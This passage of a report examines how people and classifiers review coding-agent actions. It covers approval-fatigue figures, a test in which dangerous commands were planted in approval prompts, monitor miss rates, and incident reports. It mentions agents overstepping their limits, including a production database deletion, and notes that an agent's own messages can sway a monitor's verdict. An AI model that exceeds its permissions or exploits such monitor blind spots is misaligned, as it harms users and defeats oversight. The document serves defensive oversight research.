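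YoloFS kept those three sets of changes in the holding area, where a user could still reject them. The tests don't show whether a user would have done so, because a program stood in for the user throughout. The test projects were also only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a separate speed test with the Linux source code, the final step involved more than 100,000 files, and nobody can review a list that long without a summary.

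A reviewer can be shown an agent's effects without being asked more questions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and its success rate was 99% with YoloFS and 98% without. Most of the drop in user involvement came from work inside the project folder, where YoloFS doesn't prompt the user because they can still discard every change.

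YoloFS covers only files. If `make test` wiped a table on a remote database server, the list of changed files wouldn't include the table, and discarding the changes wouldn't restore it. The researchers suggest building similar features into other systems. A database could provide some of these functions by holding an agent's changes in a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect only when someone commits it.

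### How closely people read approval prompts

An approval prompt with enough information is useful only if somebody reads it. Writers on approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many prompts, often quote the figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Ji and colleagues cite it, as does *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's post about auto mode, which gives no sample size, period or method. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

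Neither number proves that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The August post's more telling figure is that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they do push back when they have something to evaluate, though plans may also be wrong more often than single commands.

Measuring reviewers' attention requires inserting requests that are known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including all but 6 of those that the testers caught. The remaining 110 commands got past both.

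The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. The company was also arguing for replacing prompts with its classifier. But low stakes alone wouldn't explain why the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

People describe their own habits more favorably. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they look mainly at the file name and a quarter at the command or title, neither of which would reveal the database in the case of `make test`.

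Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make developers review an agent's actions closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

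Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands, production changes, or access to secrets and customer data without careful review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but a survey can't rule out that cautious people both inspect diffs and approve more carefully.

### Would a fuller view overload the reviewer?

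If people don't read one line, giving them eight items could make matters worse. Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic, whose classifier got worse at catching agents that went too far when it also read the agents' messages and the results of their tool calls. The company says the extra text makes a transcript harder to follow and gives the agent more chance to influence the verdict.

An experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, also suggests that telling people more about consequences is not enough. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People tended to set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide while the agent was waiting, and they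 then approved most of the overreach.

But the right extra context can help. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to test a classifier. After the first round, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, mainly whether a repository was public or private, what state the code was in, and rules for handling confidential data. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before.

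The facts that helped the classifier all fall under items on the list of eight. A `git push`, which uploads code, can be routine or a leak depending on whether the destination is public, so the reviewer needs to know the environment. To judge whether a command that resets files will destroy unsaved work, the reviewer needs to know the command's effect and whether the work can be recovered. The agent's commentary, which made the classifier worse, is not on the list.

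A minimal view can also be shorter than the one people get now. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, the longest Codex command was 330 characters, for a simple file task. The prompt about the executives table is shorter and much easier to judge. But none of these studies tested whether showing people all eight items helps them catch more dangerous actions.

### Would it expose private data?

A reviewer who sees everything an agent does could see customer records, passwords and private messages. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. Many of them would presumably also object to a reviewer seeing that data, especially an automated reviewer on another company's servers.

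For most of the eight items, though, the reviewer needs only facts about the data, without seeing the data itself. A summary such as "1,206 rows, production, backed up last night" describes the records without revealing any executive's name. The reviewer needs to know which account a token belongs to and what it allows, but never the token itself. To decide whether a push is a leak, the reviewer may only need to know that it goes from a private repository to a public one.

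This doesn't always work. Deciding whether a screenshot is confidential may require looking at it. Someone who already has the right to see it can decide, or the company can bar the agent from publishing images. Descriptions can also reveal sensitive information, as a table name like `layoffs_january` does, so the company may have to replace some names with neutral labels before an outsider reviews the action.

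### What public reports leave out

Anyone who wants to learn from other companies' accidents has to rely on public reports, which rarely meet the standard for review after a run. Tool access is unknown for every incident in the Agent Incident Registry, so Kumar and colleagues had to leave tool privilege out of their analysis. They also found too little information about what authority the agents had and whether anyone could reverse the harm.

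Those gaps match two of the eight items, effective permissions and means of recovery. Reports often omit the instruction as well. Wang and colleagues found that they seldom include the conversation before the harmful action. A typical report covers what the agent did, what it acted on, and how bad the harm was. That may be enough to establish that harm occurred, but the right verdict on whether narrower permissions would have prevented it is usually "cannot tell".

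Leaving such gaps open is better than guessing. If a source doesn't mention a safeguard, for example, Kumar and colleagues record it as unknown rather than assuming the agent lacked it.

The PocketOS deletion is an exception, because the founder and the hosting company together reported most of the eight items. Other companies could supply the missing items in a few lines: the identity the agent used, what that identity could do at the time, the wording of the task, and how the recovery went. They could do this without publishing customer data, though they may have to admit that they gave the agent too much access.
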